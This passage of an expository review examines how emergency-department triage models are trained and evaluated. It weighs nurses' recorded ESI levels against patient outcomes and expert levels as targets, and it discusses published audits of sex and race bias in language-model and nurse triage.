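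When the model and the ESI flag equal numbers of patients, the model's lead in the national survey shrinks from 30 percentage points to 21. In Boston, the ESI's apparent 7-point lead becomes a 17-point deficit. The models therefore predict these outcomes better even after accounting for how many patients they flag. The correction is somewhat unfair to the nurses, though, because it draws level-3 patients at random. Nurses asked to pick the most worrying ones would presumably do better.

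Levin and colleagues' matched distribution deals with both problems without a random draw. E-triage also used five levels, and it could not gain by giving more patients priority. It could move a level-3 patient up only if it predicted a higher risk for that patient than for someone it moved down. The difference between 6.2% and 1.7% is therefore more informative than a difference in AUROC.

The Boston comparisons also leave out patients with no recorded ESI level. Nguyen found that 42% of such patients under 65 and 63% of those aged 80 and over had a critical outcome. Many were probably so ill that staff took them straight to a treatment room. Staff had recognized the danger, but these cases don't count towards the ESI's measured accuracy. Missing data can also make the model less accurate. Heart rate was missing or implausible for 18% of the Boston patients with a critical outcome, compared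 with 2.5% of all patients. Xie and colleagues filled such gaps with the typical value, so the model was given an ordinary heart rate for some of the sickest patients.

Matching cannot remove the advantage a model gets from being trained and graded on the same outcome. Nurses following the handbook assign suicidal patients to level 2, although these patients rarely need intensive care. Each one lowers the ESI's score, while the model improves its own score by learning to rank them lower. A fairer test would use outcomes that the model was not trained on. Levin and colleagues partly did this by checking e-triage against high blood levels of troponin, a sign of heart damage, and lactate, which often rises in severe illness. E-triage again did as well as the ESI or better. However, the check covers only a selected group, the patients whose physicians ordered those tests.

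Most of the lead that Wu and colleagues' model had over the nurse's triage level came from information that nurses already record. In the patients set aside for testing, the model's AUROC was 0.828, compared with 0.746 for the triage level alone. A simple regression that combined the level with five vital signs reached 0.805, which closed about 70% of the gap. The model also used the nurse's level as an input, and its AUROC fell to 0.817 without it, so the nurse's judgment may have added a little.

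## Does a bad outcome show that a patient was urgent on arrival?

A model trained on outcomes ranks patients by how likely they are to do badly, but triage is meant to rank them by how much waiting would harm them. The two rankings can differ because some patients do badly however quickly they get care, and others recover only because someone treated them at once.

### Risk and urgency

For a given patient and a given delay,

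urgency = expected harm if care is delayed − expected harm if care is prompt

Each patient gets either prompt or delayed care, so the record contains only the patient's outcome under the care that staff gave.

Suppose a man and a woman arrive together when one bed is free and the next will be free in an hour. The man has several failing organs and a 20% risk of death no matter how quickly he is treated. The woman has anaphylaxis, and her risk of death is 1% if she gets epinephrine at once and 15% if she waits an hour.

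| Patient | Risk if treated at once | Risk after an hour | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with organ failure | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Woman with anaphylaxis | 1% | 15% | 14 points |

If the man gets the bed, the expected number of deaths is 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35. If the woman gets it, it is 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21. A model that predicts death would rank the man first, even if every past patient with anaphylaxis had waited an hour, because the woman's 15% risk is still below the man's 20%.

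Risk and urgency often go together, though. Let r be a patient's risk if care is delayed and f the fraction of that risk that prompt care removes, so that urgency is f × r. If f is the same for everyone, ranking patients by r also ranks them by urgency. A defender of outcome labels can reasonably argue that sicker patients usually gain more from prompt care. The argument fails for the two patients above because f is 0 for the man and 14/15 for the woman. The case for outcome labels therefore depends largely on how much f varies among ordinary emergency patients, which is hard to measure.

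The idea of ranking patients by what delay would cost them is not new. Horvitz and Seiver (2013), in *Time-Critical Action*, a paper first presented in 1997, described an experimental triage tool for accident scenes that used this formula:

expected cost of delay = expected value of the best action now − expected value of the best action later

Both values are averages over the conditions the patient might have, weighted by their probabilities. The tool estimated the probabilities from signs that a paramedic could see, and trauma specialists supplied curves showing how survival falls with delay for each type of injury. In one example, an unconscious motorcyclist most likely has a severe, permanent brain injury, for which speed makes little difference, but there is a 10% chance of bleeding inside the skull. If an hour's delay cut survival after such bleeding from 70% to 40%, to use invented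 figures, it would lower this patient's overall chance of survival by 3 percentage points (10% of 30), entirely because of the less likely diagnosis.

Horvitz and Seiver also distinguish harm that grows steadily with delay from harm that jumps at a deadline. If a treatment works only in the first three hours, a patient can wait one hour without harm but loses a great deal by waiting four. The right order for treating patients can therefore depend on the length of the queue, which neither an ESI level nor a risk score takes into account. The survival curves were experts' estimates, so the tool could be no better than the experts' knowledge of how delay affects patients.

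Few triage studies attempt anything like this. *Are 5-level triage systems improved by using a symptom based approach?*, a Danish cohort study, notes that researchers have not agreed on what determines true urgency. They usually rely on indirect signs. For example, in *Comparing complaint-based triage scales and early warning scores for emergency department triage*, Schinkel, Bergsma and colleagues (2022) tested two scores at a Dutch trauma center against "surrogate markers for true urgency".

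### Dangers that treatment removes

Ivanov and colleagues, who developed KATE, point out that outcome labels can miss patients whom staff treat successfully. Their examples include anaphylaxis, low blood sugar and opioid overdose, all of which drugs can reverse within minutes. If the label is intensive care or death, most of these patients count as having had no bad outcome. A model trained on that label learns to rate their symptoms as fairly low risk, and its risk estimate is lower still if the hospital treats them well.

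Developers can address this by counting urgent treatments as outcomes. A label that includes epinephrine, concentrated glucose and naloxone, the antidote to opioids, would mark all three kinds of patient as urgent even if they went home the same day. The Kaiser Permanente rules count some treatments as outcomes. *The validity of the canadian triage and acuity scale* similarly tests that scale against elderly patients' need for immediate life-saving interventions.

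A treatment label fixes the clearest failures but introduces other errors. It records what staff did, so if nobody tests a patient with low blood sugar, the patient gets no glucose and is labeled safe. If the label covers only treatments in the first hour, it also misses patients whom a nurse wrongly left in the waiting room for two hours. And it can't distinguish patients whom treatment helped from those it didn't. If staff put the man with organ failure on a ventilator within minutes, he gets the same label as the woman with anaphylaxis.

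Treatment given before or after the emergency department visit can also go uncounted, as it did for the Kaiser heart attack patients who went almost straight to the catheterization laboratory. Sax and colleagues considered the "too urgent" label so unreliable in that study that they excluded all 118 patients who had it.

### Outcomes that depend on the triage level

A nurse's level affects how soon the patient gets care, which can affect the outcome. An outcome model therefore learns the risks that remain after nurses have set their priorities. Here are two invented groups of 100 patients each:

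| Group | Deaths if treated promptly | Deaths if made to wait | What nurses do | Deaths in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crushing chest pain | 2 | 8 | Treat promptly | 2 |
| General weakness | 3 | 4 | Make them wait | 4 |

A model trained on these records predicts twice the risk for patients with weakness as for patients with chest pain, which is accurate only while the department keeps its current priorities. If the department followed the model and reversed them, 8 patients with chest pain and 3 with weakness would die, for a total of 11 instead of 6.

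The same effect appears in a formula. If staff treat a share s of similar patients promptly, then

risk in the records = r × (1 − s × f)

For the patients with chest pain, r is 8%, s is 1 and f is 0.75, so the recorded risk is 2%. The recorded risk falls furthest below r when patients benefit a lot from fast treatment (high f) and nurses reliably recognize them (high s), so outcome labels are most misleading for the patients whom triage already handles well.

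Adding the nurse's level or the waiting time to the model's inputs does not solve the problem. Nurses speed up care for patients who look ill, but the record does not fully describe how patients looked. Among patients with similar records, those who got care sooner may die more often because they were sicker, and a model could wrongly learn that waiting is safe. A department could limit the damage by using the model only to move patients up the queue, but the patients they passed would wait longer.

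The triage level seems to affect the speed of care more for some conditions than for others. Sax and colleagues studied 5,929 Kaiser patients with a type of brain hemorrhage, a torn aorta or a major heart attack, and adjusted for differences such as age, vital signs and main complaint. Physicians typically ordered a head scan for undertriaged hemorrhage patients after 15.2 minutes, versus 12.8 minutes for correctly triaged ones, and drugs to lower blood pressure after 118 minutes versus 85. Undertriaged patients with a torn aorta waited 46 minutes for a chest scan order instead of 37, and 48 minutes for a beta-blocker order instead of 31. For heart attack patients, the differences in ordering an electrocardiogram and a blood test for heart damage were under a minute. Triage nurses at these hospitals follow a protocol for rapid electrocardiograms, so patients with a possible heart attack get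 one quickly at any level.

The triage level may not have caused all of these delays. A torn aorta with unusual symptoms is harder for both the nurse and the physician to recognize, and the adjustments may not fully account for that. For heart attacks, the definition of undertriage may also have hidden a delay. A level 2 patient counts as undertriaged if they reach the catheterization laboratory within an hour, so fast care itself can put a patient in the undertriaged group. The researchers did not measure whether any of the delays led to deaths.

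### Estimating what a wait does

To estimate urgency directly, researchers need patients who waited different lengths of time for reasons unrelated to their condition. Chan and Gruber (2019), in *Triage Judgments in the Emergency Department*, found a source of such variation in about 11 million emergency visits to US veterans' hospitals. Patients who arrive at a given time get whichever nurse is at the desk, so the economists could treat the assignment as nearly random. If one nurse's patients die more often than another's, the nurses are the likely cause.

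They found that nurses affected mortality. Among patients with a predicted risk of death above zero, having a nurse whose measured effect on deaths was one standard deviation higher raised mortality by 20%. Differences in how long nurses made patients wait and which ESI levels they assigned explained up to 80% of the nurses' effect. An outcome label therefore partly reflects who was on duty, and the part due to triage is not negligible. *Provider Discretion and Variation in Resource Allocation*, a later paper on 108 emergency departments, reports many "inversions", in which sicker patients waited longer than healthier ones.

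Chan and Gruber conclude that an algorithm should learn from nurses whose patients do well instead of from the average nurse. That would answer one objection to copying recorded levels, but their method would be hard to turn into an urgency score for individual patients. The level a nurse assigns affects more than how long a patient waits, because other staff use it to judge how worried to be. A difference in deaths between nurses whose patients wait less and nurses whose patients wait longer therefore isn't purely an effect of waiting.

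A study would also need many patients. Suppose similar patients die at a rate of 2.0% after a short wait and 2.3% after a long one. A study would need about 37,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers could find that many in a national database for emergency visits as a whole, but not for every combination of age, complaint and vital signs. For most individual patients, a causal estimate would have to rely heavily on data from patients who are only roughly similar.

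### Local practice and unavoidable deaths

Hospital admission and intensive care are decisions as well as outcomes. If one hospital monitors patients with severe pneumonia on an ordinary ward and another sends them to intensive care, a model trained on the second hospital's data will assign a higher risk to the same symptoms. Unequal access to care can also distort these labels.

The length of an emergency visit can change the decision to admit. *Average Response Curves for Treatment Time in the Emergency Department* (2022) estimates the causal effect of time under treatment, excluding time in the waiting room, on patients with abdominal pain. The estimated risk of admitting someone with low health needs was 1.6% if staff kept the patient for three hours and leveled off at around 6% for longer stays. An admission label can therefore partly reflect how quickly a department works.

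Developers can choose outcomes that depend less on local practice, such as death or the use of a ventilator. These are rarer, so a model has fewer examples to learn from, and they miss more of the patients whom treatment saved. Death may also be the outcome for which speed matters least. A man with terminal cancer who comes in for pain relief and dies in hospital nine days later counts as a death in many studies, although seeing him sooner would not have saved him. He needed to be seen quickly because of his pain, which a label based on death does not measure.

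A short window would exclude this man. The Luzhou model from the previous section, for example, counts only critical events within 72 hours of triage. But a short window includes people who die within hours and could not have been saved, and it can exclude patients who die because of a delay. Someone with sepsis who waits four hours for antibiotics may die of organ failure on the sixth day. A 72-hour window would count that patient only if they had another critical event within it, such as admission to intensive care. No single cutoff can avoid both errors, because the time of death doesn't show whether faster care would have prevented it.

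### Why the Duke researchers did not rely on outcomes

In November 2026, a group led from Duke University tried an outcome standard but decided against using it as their main one. Their paper, *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), presents SAFE-Triage, a set of tests for triage tools that patients use themselves before going to hospital. The group compared two such tools. In one, GPT-5.2 follows a structured prompt to do the whole task. In the other, a statistical model chooses the ESI level and a language model mainly writes the text.

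The researchers first compared the tools with the levels that nurses had recorded for 10,030 visits in the Boston database. The GPT-5.2 tool matched the nurse's level in 57.5% of visits and gave a less urgent level in 13.1%. The statistical tool matched the nurse's level in 42.8% and gave a less urgent level in 29.8%. The statistical tool had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to the same visits. On visits held back from the fitting, it matched the nurse's level only 39.6% of the time.

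Some of the disagreement came from missing information, since the nurses could see the patients and their vital signs and the tools had access to neither. This may help explain why the GPT-5.2 tool gave a less urgent level to 67.1% of the patients whom nurses had put at level 1, and why the statistical tool did so for 85.1%. Overall agreement was also a poor guide to safety. When the researchers replaced the patient's main complaint with a standard code, the GPT-5.2 tool's agreement with nurses rose to 60.1%, but its undertriage more than doubled, to 27.6%.

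Heerschap and colleagues then asked whether outcomes would support the nurses' levels. For 10,000 of these visits, they decided in advance which levels would fit each outcome:

| Outcome | Levels that fit | Patients | Nurse's level fits | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1–2 | 281 | 237 | 44 | 0 |
| Intensive care for 8 days or more | 1–2 | 159 | 142 | 17 | 0 |
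| Intensive care for up to 7 days | 2–3 | 1,543 | 1,120 | 2 | 421 |
| Admission without intensive care | 3–4 | 8,017 | 3,642 | 4 | 4,371 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 5,141 | 67 | 4,792 |

By this standard, nurses overtriaged 47.92% of the patients and undertriaged 0.67%. Both figures depend heavily on which outcomes are matched to which triage levels. If level 2 also counted as correct for patients admitted without intensive care, overtriage would fall to about 10%. That change would be easy to defend, because a patient with a suspected stroke belongs at level 2 even if an ordinary ward turns out to be enough. If a short stay in intensive care required level 1 or 2, undertriage would rise to 3.1%.

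The undertriage rate is low partly because patients admitted without intensive care count as undertriaged only if the nurse chose level 5. They make up 80% of the sample, and only four were put at that level. Among the 440 patients who died or spent at least eight days in intensive care, nurses had put 61, or 14%, at level 3. All 44 of the deaths that count as undertriage were at level 3. Some of these patients may have had sepsis that was missed, while others may have been dying of an untreatable illness. Both groups count as undertriaged because the mapping leaves out the cause of death.

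Heerschap and colleagues did not use outcomes as their main standard because outcomes do not directly measure acuity on arrival. A patient may have been in danger but avoided intensive care because staff acted in time. Outcomes also depend on other illnesses, the response to treatment and local admission practices. These are good reasons not to mark a patient's triage level as wrong based on what happened later, but they don't make the recorded levels correct. The researchers acknowledge that a tool may be right when it disagrees with the nurse, and they had no expert levels to settle such disagreements in the large comparison. Outcomes could still have helped them choose which records to check. An expert could read the triage notes of those 61 patients in a few days and judge which ones a nurse should have recognized as urgent.

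Every patient in the sample had been admitted, so it leaves out many of the patients for whom outcomes are most misleading, such as those treated for anaphylaxis and sent home. It also can't show overtriage among people who went home without needing any tests, or undertriage among people discharged by mistake. Only 43 of the 10,030 patients were at level 4 or 5, so the study gives almost no information about whether the tools can recognize people who don't need emergency care.

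### Can deaths show which triage scale is best?

Researchers also use outcomes to compare whole triage scales, which avoids judging individual patients. In the largest recent attempt, *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization*, van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues (2025) analyzed 696,518 visits to seven Dutch emergency departments that used the ESI, the Manchester Triage System or the Netherlands Triage Standard. They merged the levels of each scale into four. They reasoned that a good scale should have no deaths among its least urgent patients and steadily more as urgency increases.

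The study reports mortality in the least urgent group as 0.8% for the ESI, 6.3% for Manchester and 12.4% for the Dutch standard. These figures are actually each group's share of all the hospital deaths under that scale, so they depend partly on how many patients the scale puts in the group. The ESI put 13% of its patients there and the Dutch standard 39%. Dividing deaths by patients gives the death rates:

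| Urgency group | ESI | Manchester | Netherlands standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not urgent | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Urgent | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| Very urgent | 5.2% | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| Most urgent | 25.7% | 22.4% | 8.3% |

The ESI still separates the groups best, but the gap in the least urgent group is much smaller than it appears from the published percentages. Only one of the six hospitals used the ESI, so the comparison is also partly between hospitals. Hospital specialists had referred about half of the patients rated "not urgent" under the Dutch standard. Some of these patients may have had a high risk of death but little to gain from another quick examination, because they had already been assessed. A scale that ranked urgency correctly could put such patients in its lowest group and appear less accurate because more of that group died.

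In a published reply, *Comment on van wegen et al*, Mirhaghi (2025) accepted deaths as a standard but argued that the ESI is not accurate enough, even though it outperformed the other scales. Of the ESI patients who died in the emergency department, 11% had been placed at levels 3 to 5, which Mirhaghi considers unacceptably high. The share was 40% among those who went on to intensive, cardiac or medium care. Mirhaghi also reports a 30% "mistriage rate" for deaths in the department and calls it consistent with the Kaiser results. But that figure adds percentages of two different groups, the 11% of dying patients who were undertriaged and the 19% of survivors who were at level 1 or 2. Very few patients died, and the error rate among all patients was below 20%.

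Counting survivors at levels 1 and 2 as overtriaged is a larger problem. Under this rule, assigning level 1 to a woman with anaphylaxis is an error if epinephrine saves her but correct if she dies. A hospital that got better at saving its sickest patients would therefore appear to overtriage more.

Mirhaghi suspects that most mistriage involves patients with acute complaints, especially chest pain, and recommends giving triage staff electrocardiograms and rapid blood tests for heart damage. These tests could reveal some of the danger in time to act, and they would help whether a developer trained the AI on nurses' acuity levels or on deterioration. They could also make the triage level matter less, as apparently happened with Kaiser's heart attack patients, who typically had an electrocardiogram ordered within five minutes whether or not the nurse had undertriaged them.

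## Which target treats groups of patients more equally?

Triage treats two groups equally if equally urgent patients get the same priority, whatever their race, sex or income. Nurses seem to give some groups less urgent levels for the same symptoms, so recorded levels fall short of this standard. Outcome labels leave out the nurse's opinion but depend on the care each group later received, which can be just as unequal. Neither target is fairer in general, but bias in recorded levels is easier to detect because researchers can show a nurse or a model the same case with only the patient's identity changed, whereas they can't repeat a patient's hospital stay that way.

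### Do nurses rate the same patient differently?

Studies of hospital records have found that nurses give Black and Hispanic patients less urgent ESI levels than White patients with the same main complaint. That alone doesn't prove bias, because patients with the same complaint can differ in how sick they are. "Abdominal pain" can mean a stomach bug or a ruptured appendix, and people without a family doctor may come to the emergency department with milder problems, or with worse ones because they put off care.

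Romero Milà, Coggan and colleagues (2026) used a program to apply the handbook's criteria for levels 2 and 3 to triage records from about 1.4 million visits to four emergency departments. They compared the levels nurses had given to matched patients. Hispanic and Black patients were less likely than White patients to get the more urgent level, and the gap was larger among patients the program rated as lower risk.

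One explanation for the gap is that nurses may

 choose the more urgent level more readily for White patients when danger signs are weak. A patient with an obvious danger sign gets level 2 regardless of race, but the handbook leaves more to the nurse's judgment when the signs are weaker. Much of the gap would then be overtriage that White patients receive and others don't. The gap would still matter, because that caution protects the few patients with weak signs who turn out to be seriously ill.

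Alternatively, the nurses may have noticed something the program missed. The program matches keywords, so it can overlook a danger that a nurse described in unusual words, and it can't find one that nobody wrote down. If nurses write shorter notes for patients who need an interpreter, the program will underrate those patients' risk.

Admission rates can help separate the two explanations. If White patients got level 2 because they looked sicker, physicians should have admitted them more often than Black and Hispanic patients with similar records. If nurses were more cautious with White patients, those at level 2 should have been admitted less often than other patients at that level. The check isn't conclusive, because physicians may share the nurses' bias.

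*Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities by Race* (2026) reports an experiment that held the patient's condition fixed. Researchers filmed four triage cases, with correct levels drawn from the ESI handbook, using a White, a Black and a Hispanic actor for each. Each nurse saw one randomly chosen version of each case. The 191 nurses completed 721 cases. They chose too low an urgency in 18% of cases with a White actor, 22% with a Black actor and 24% with a Hispanic actor.

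Those raw differences could easily be chance (p = 0.48). After adjustment for the actor's sex and for differences among cases, nurses and hospitals, the odds of undertriage were 1.68 times as high for Hispanic actors as for White actors (95% confidence interval 1.002 to 2.82) and 1.53 times as high for Black actors (0.91 to 2.56). Where the nurses would send the patient did not differ by the actor's race. This is weak evidence of bias. Each group also had only one actor per case, so a Hispanic actor who happened to look more comfortable than the White actor would have produced the same result.

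### Leaving race out of the inputs

If nurses do underrate some groups, a model trained on their levels will learn to underrate them too. Whether leaving race out of the model's inputs prevents this depends on what else is in the record.

Suppose 200 patients with the same symptoms should all be at level 2. Half are in group A, where nurses put 70% at level 2, and half are in group B, where nurses put 45% at level 2 and the rest at level 3. If nothing in the record distinguishes the groups, the model learns a 57.5% probability of level 2 for everyone. Because level 2 is the most likely level, the model assigns it to all 200 patients, and the gap between the groups disappears.

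Now suppose the record shows who needed an interpreter, which was 80 patients in group B and none in group A. Nurses put 45% of those 80 at level 2, so the model outputs level 3 for all of them. Nurses put 79 of the other 120 patients (66%) at level 2, so the model outputs level 2 for all of those. It therefore gives level 2 to everyone in group A but only 20 of the 100 patients in group B. The gap between the groups is 80 percentage points, up from 25 in the nurses' ratings, although race was never an input.

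Most substitutes for race are weaker than this. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) found that White patients in the Boston database were more likely than Black patients at the same acuity level to have arrived by ambulance. GPT-4o-mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of greater severity, so it could favor White patients even without data on race. But ambulance patients often are sicker, so removing the mode of arrival would also discard useful information.

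Removing the patient's sex has worked better, at least in one test. Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons*, trained a language model to predict nurses' recorded levels, first at a hospital in Bordeaux, which uses a French five-level scale, and then in Boston. A second language model switched the patient's sex in each record and kept the clinical details the same. The trained model was more likely to give the less urgent level to the female version, by 1.1 percentage points in Bordeaux and 2.2 in Boston.

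The researchers then retrained the Boston model on records without any mention of sex. The difference between the average levels it predicted for men and women fell from 0.033 of a level to less than 0.001, though equal averages would be wrong if the men were sicker. Its agreement with the nurses rose slightly, from a kappa of 0.60 to 0.63, so knowing the patient's sex clearly added little to its ability to predict the nurses' levels.

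### Bias from the labels and bias from general training

A language model is trained on a vast amount of general text before it is trained on triage records, so its bias could come from that text rather than from nurses. To separate the two sources, Guerra-Adames and colleagues compared their Bordeaux model with a smaller one trained only on that hospital's records. In both models, changing the patient from a man to a woman lowered the urgency more often than the reverse change did, by 1.1 percentage points in the larger model and 1.0 in the smaller one. Changing the patient from a woman to a man raised it more often than the reverse change did, by 1.0 and 0.4 points. The hospital's records therefore probably account for much of the bias, and general training may have added to it.

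The model's inputs also included the triage nurse's sex, and the bias was clearest for patients triaged by female nurses and close to zero for those triaged by male nurses. Bias from general training alone would be unlikely to follow that pattern. Guerra-Adames and colleagues caution that the effects are small and that they measured a model's predictions, which may differ from what nurses do at the bedside.

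Models not trained on nurses' levels can also be biased. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, gave five general models 9,346 pairs of cases from the Boston database. The two versions of each case differed only in the patient's sex and an invented first name. The table below puts both studies on the same scale, using rates calculated from their published results.

| Model | Trained on nurses' levels | Woman's version less urgent | Man's version less urgent | Difference in points |
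|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral NeMo, Bordeaux | yes | 4.8% | 3.7% | 1.1 |
| Mistral NeMo, Boston | yes | 15.2% | 13.0% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | no | 8.2% | 3.8% | 4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | no | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | no | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | no | 6.1% | 6.6% | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | no | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 |

DeepSeek had the largest bias against women. The bias was worst for chest pain, where the woman's version got the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man's in 10. Training on nurses' levels does not seem to produce more sex bias than a general model may already have, though the samples are not fully comparable because Young and Matthews deliberately included many patients from the rarer ESI levels.

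Young and Matthews put more weight on how often the two versions got different levels at all, which ranged from 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron. For some models, this mostly measures inconsistency. Removing the name, age and sex should have made the two versions identical, but DeepSeek still gave them different levels in 11.9% of pairs, almost the same as before, and Nemotron did so in 63.5%. This random variation should affect both sexes equally, so the last column of the table is a better measure of bias.

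Telling models to ignore demographics reduced Gemini's bias against women but barely changed DeepSeek's. With the same instruction, GPT-4.1-Nano gave the two versions different levels in 38.1% of pairs, up from 9.9% without it.

### Race and social circumstances

On race, general models have sometimes leaned in the opposite direction from nurses. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 12 versions of each patient, combining two sexes with six racial groups. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average level of 2.38 and White men 3.05, although the clinical details were the same. None of the models rated White men as the most urgent group. The paper suggests that developers' efforts to make the models' answers less prejudiced may have caused this. One model, o3-mini, had no significant bias. The published version reports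 2,280 scenarios, based on only 190 patients, and all the models date from early 2025 or before.

A larger audit found a similar tendency. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes how researchers gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds. According to a summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for patients labeled as high-income. Greater urgency is not always a benefit, since unnecessary invasive procedures carry risks.

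Training on nurses' levels can suppress such reactions. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested the children's hospital model described earlier and nine others. The researchers added one detail at a time to 352 cases, such as the family being uninsured or needing an interpreter, and told the models to ignore such details. The original Qwen2.5-7B changed its level in 16.0% of cases, while the version trained on nurses' levels did so in 5.3%. The original model rated 17.0% of children as more urgent when told they needed an interpreter, compared with 4.8% when told they spoke English. After training, both figures were 1.7%.

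The trained model still responded to added phrases. When the researchers added that the child was having a seizure, it assigned a more urgent level in every case. It also remained somewhat sensitive to social details. Mentioning commercial insurance made the level less urgent for 7.7% of children, while saying that the child was uninsured did so for 4.0%.

These results make training on recorded levels look fairer than it may be. Aljohani and colleagues list complaints, vital signs and clinical notes in the hospital data, but no fields for race or insurance, so the model had little chance to learn how nurses respond to them. If nurses had underrated pain in Black children, the model could still have learned to give less weight to symptoms and wording common in those children's notes. An audit that keeps the clinical text fixed and adds a label such as race cannot detect this. Aljohani and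 colleagues acknowledge that the model may have inherited bias from its training labels.

To find that kind of bias, researchers need a more accurate acuity level for each real patient. Experts could assign one after reading the notes with the patient's race, name and language removed. This would keep them from favoring a group directly, but they would still depend on what the nurse chose to write down.

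### When outcomes understate need

Outcome labels have been unfair in a different way, and the best-known example comes from outside triage. Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra help with managing their health. It predicted the cost of each patient's care and used that as a stand-in for need. Aljohani and colleagues explain that because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than White patients who were no sicker. More accurate cost predictions would not have solved the problem, because cost was the wrong thing to predict.

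Admission and intensive care can understate need in the same way. To receive either, a patient has to reach the hospital, stay long enough for a physician to assess them, and convince that physician that they are seriously ill. A diagnosis also requires a test, and models often learn from test results, which exist only for patients someone chose to test. For this reason, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, compared testing of Black and White adults in emergency departments.

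Chang and colleagues matched patients on age, sex, main complaint and triage level. Matching on triage level is reasonable but can hide part of the problem. If nurses underrate how sick Black patients are, a Black patient at level 3 is on average sicker than a White patient at the same level and should get more tests. Equal testing rates would then mean Black patients were getting too few tests.

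The same problem affects studies that use later care to judge nurses. Zhang cites the Kaiser Permanente finding that Black men were 41% more likely than White women to be undertriaged. *ER Triage for Children's Behavioral Health Too Often Wrong, Shows Bias* (2026), a summary from Lurie Children's, reports that Black and Hispanic children with mental or behavioral symptoms were also more likely to be undertriaged. If these patients received less care than they needed, the true gaps are larger than the studies found.

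### Two equally ill groups under three labels

Suppose two groups of 100 patients are equally ill. In each group, 20 patients should be at level 2, and 10 of those need intensive care even if staff treat them promptly. The hospital serves group B less well in several ways:

| Label | What goes wrong for group B | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse recorded level 2 | Nurses are less cautious when the signs are unclear | 16 | 12 |
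| Experts assigned level 2 | More of the notes leave out a danger sign | 18 | 16 |
| Patient went to intensive care | Two who needed it went to an ordinary ward | 10 | 8 |

A model that can tell the groups apart, directly or through a proxy such as an interpreter's presence, will learn to rate group B as less urgent from any of these labels. The apparent shortfall is 25% with recorded levels, 11% with expert levels and 20% with intensive care. These numbers are invented, and recorded levels would be the fairest of the three at a hospital with fair nurses but unequal access to intensive care.

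Unequal treatment can also push an outcome label in the opposite direction. Nurses gave level 2 to four fewer patients in group B. Suppose those four wait longer, and the delay causes two of them to deteriorate and go to intensive care. Each group now has 10 patients in intensive care, so the label looks fair. A model trained on it would give the groups equal priority, which would end the extra waits and prevent those two patients from deteriorating. When the developer retrained the model on the new records, group B would have 8 intensive care patients and the other group 10, so the model would start to rank group B lower.

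Outcomes can also mislead when they are used to check a finished model for fairness. A common check is whether patients at the same predicted level have the same outcomes in every group. Young and Matthews applied it to DeepSeek, using hospital admission as the outcome. At every level the model assigned, admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. DeepSeek passed this check even though it had the strongest bias against women in the paired cases.

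A fair model can also fail the usual check. Suppose a model correctly gives level 2 to 20 patients in each group, and staff treat them all promptly. Ten patients in each group need intensive care, but two of those in group B are sent to an ordinary ward instead. Because 50% of group A's level-2 patients go to intensive care and only 40% of group B's do, the model appears to overrate group B. A developer who corrected for this would move some of group B's patients down to level 3, where they would wait longer because the hospital had already given their group too little care.

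## Can a triage model be tested against expert levels and outcomes together?

Researchers can test a model against both expert levels and outcomes, which is more informative than using either alone because the two go wrong for different reasons. If a model gives low priority to a patient experts would have seen first, and the patient then needs a ventilator, the model very probably made a mistake. The combined test helps much less when the experts and the outcome disagree.

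Ivanov and colleagues ran a simple version of this test by comparing KATE's levels with hospital admissions. Hang Sheung Wong and Tsz Kwan Wong went further in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, published in January 2026.

### A model graded twice in Hong Kong

The study used Hong Kong's five-category scale, not the ESI. Category 1 is the most urgent, and each category has a target wait, such as no wait for category 1, 30 minutes for category 3 and three hours for category 5. The results may not carry over to the ESI, which has no such targets.

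Wong and Wong sampled 236 visits, about 20 from one random day in each month of 2023, slightly oversampling the rare categories. Two nurses with over ten years of emergency experience each assigned a category from the triage information alone. They did not know the original nurse's category or what happened to the patient later. A third senior nurse settled their disagreements.

The system uses DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, and gives it reference material for each patient. It first summarizes the triage note and selects up to two relevant sections of the Hong Kong guidelines. It then predicts which specialty will treat the patient and searches 3,000 visits from 2024 for similar patients in the same age group and specialty. The model assesses the patient's general risk, the guidelines and the similar cases separately before choosing a category. Nobody had checked the categories of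 the past cases, so the system partly copies nurses' recorded decisions, though the guidelines may correct some errors.

The system matched the senior nurses' consensus on 80.2% of patients (quadratic weighted kappa 0.902), compared with 54.2% (kappa 0.801) for DeepSeek-V3 without the reference material. The similar cases helped most in categories 3 and 4, and the guidelines helped most in category 1.

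The two senior nurses had a kappa of 0.887 with each other, and Wong and Wong conclude that the system agrees with the consensus about as well as experts agree among themselves. This comparison favors the system because the nurses' shared answer became the consensus whenever they agreed. Each nurse would therefore probably have scored higher against the consensus than against the other nurse.

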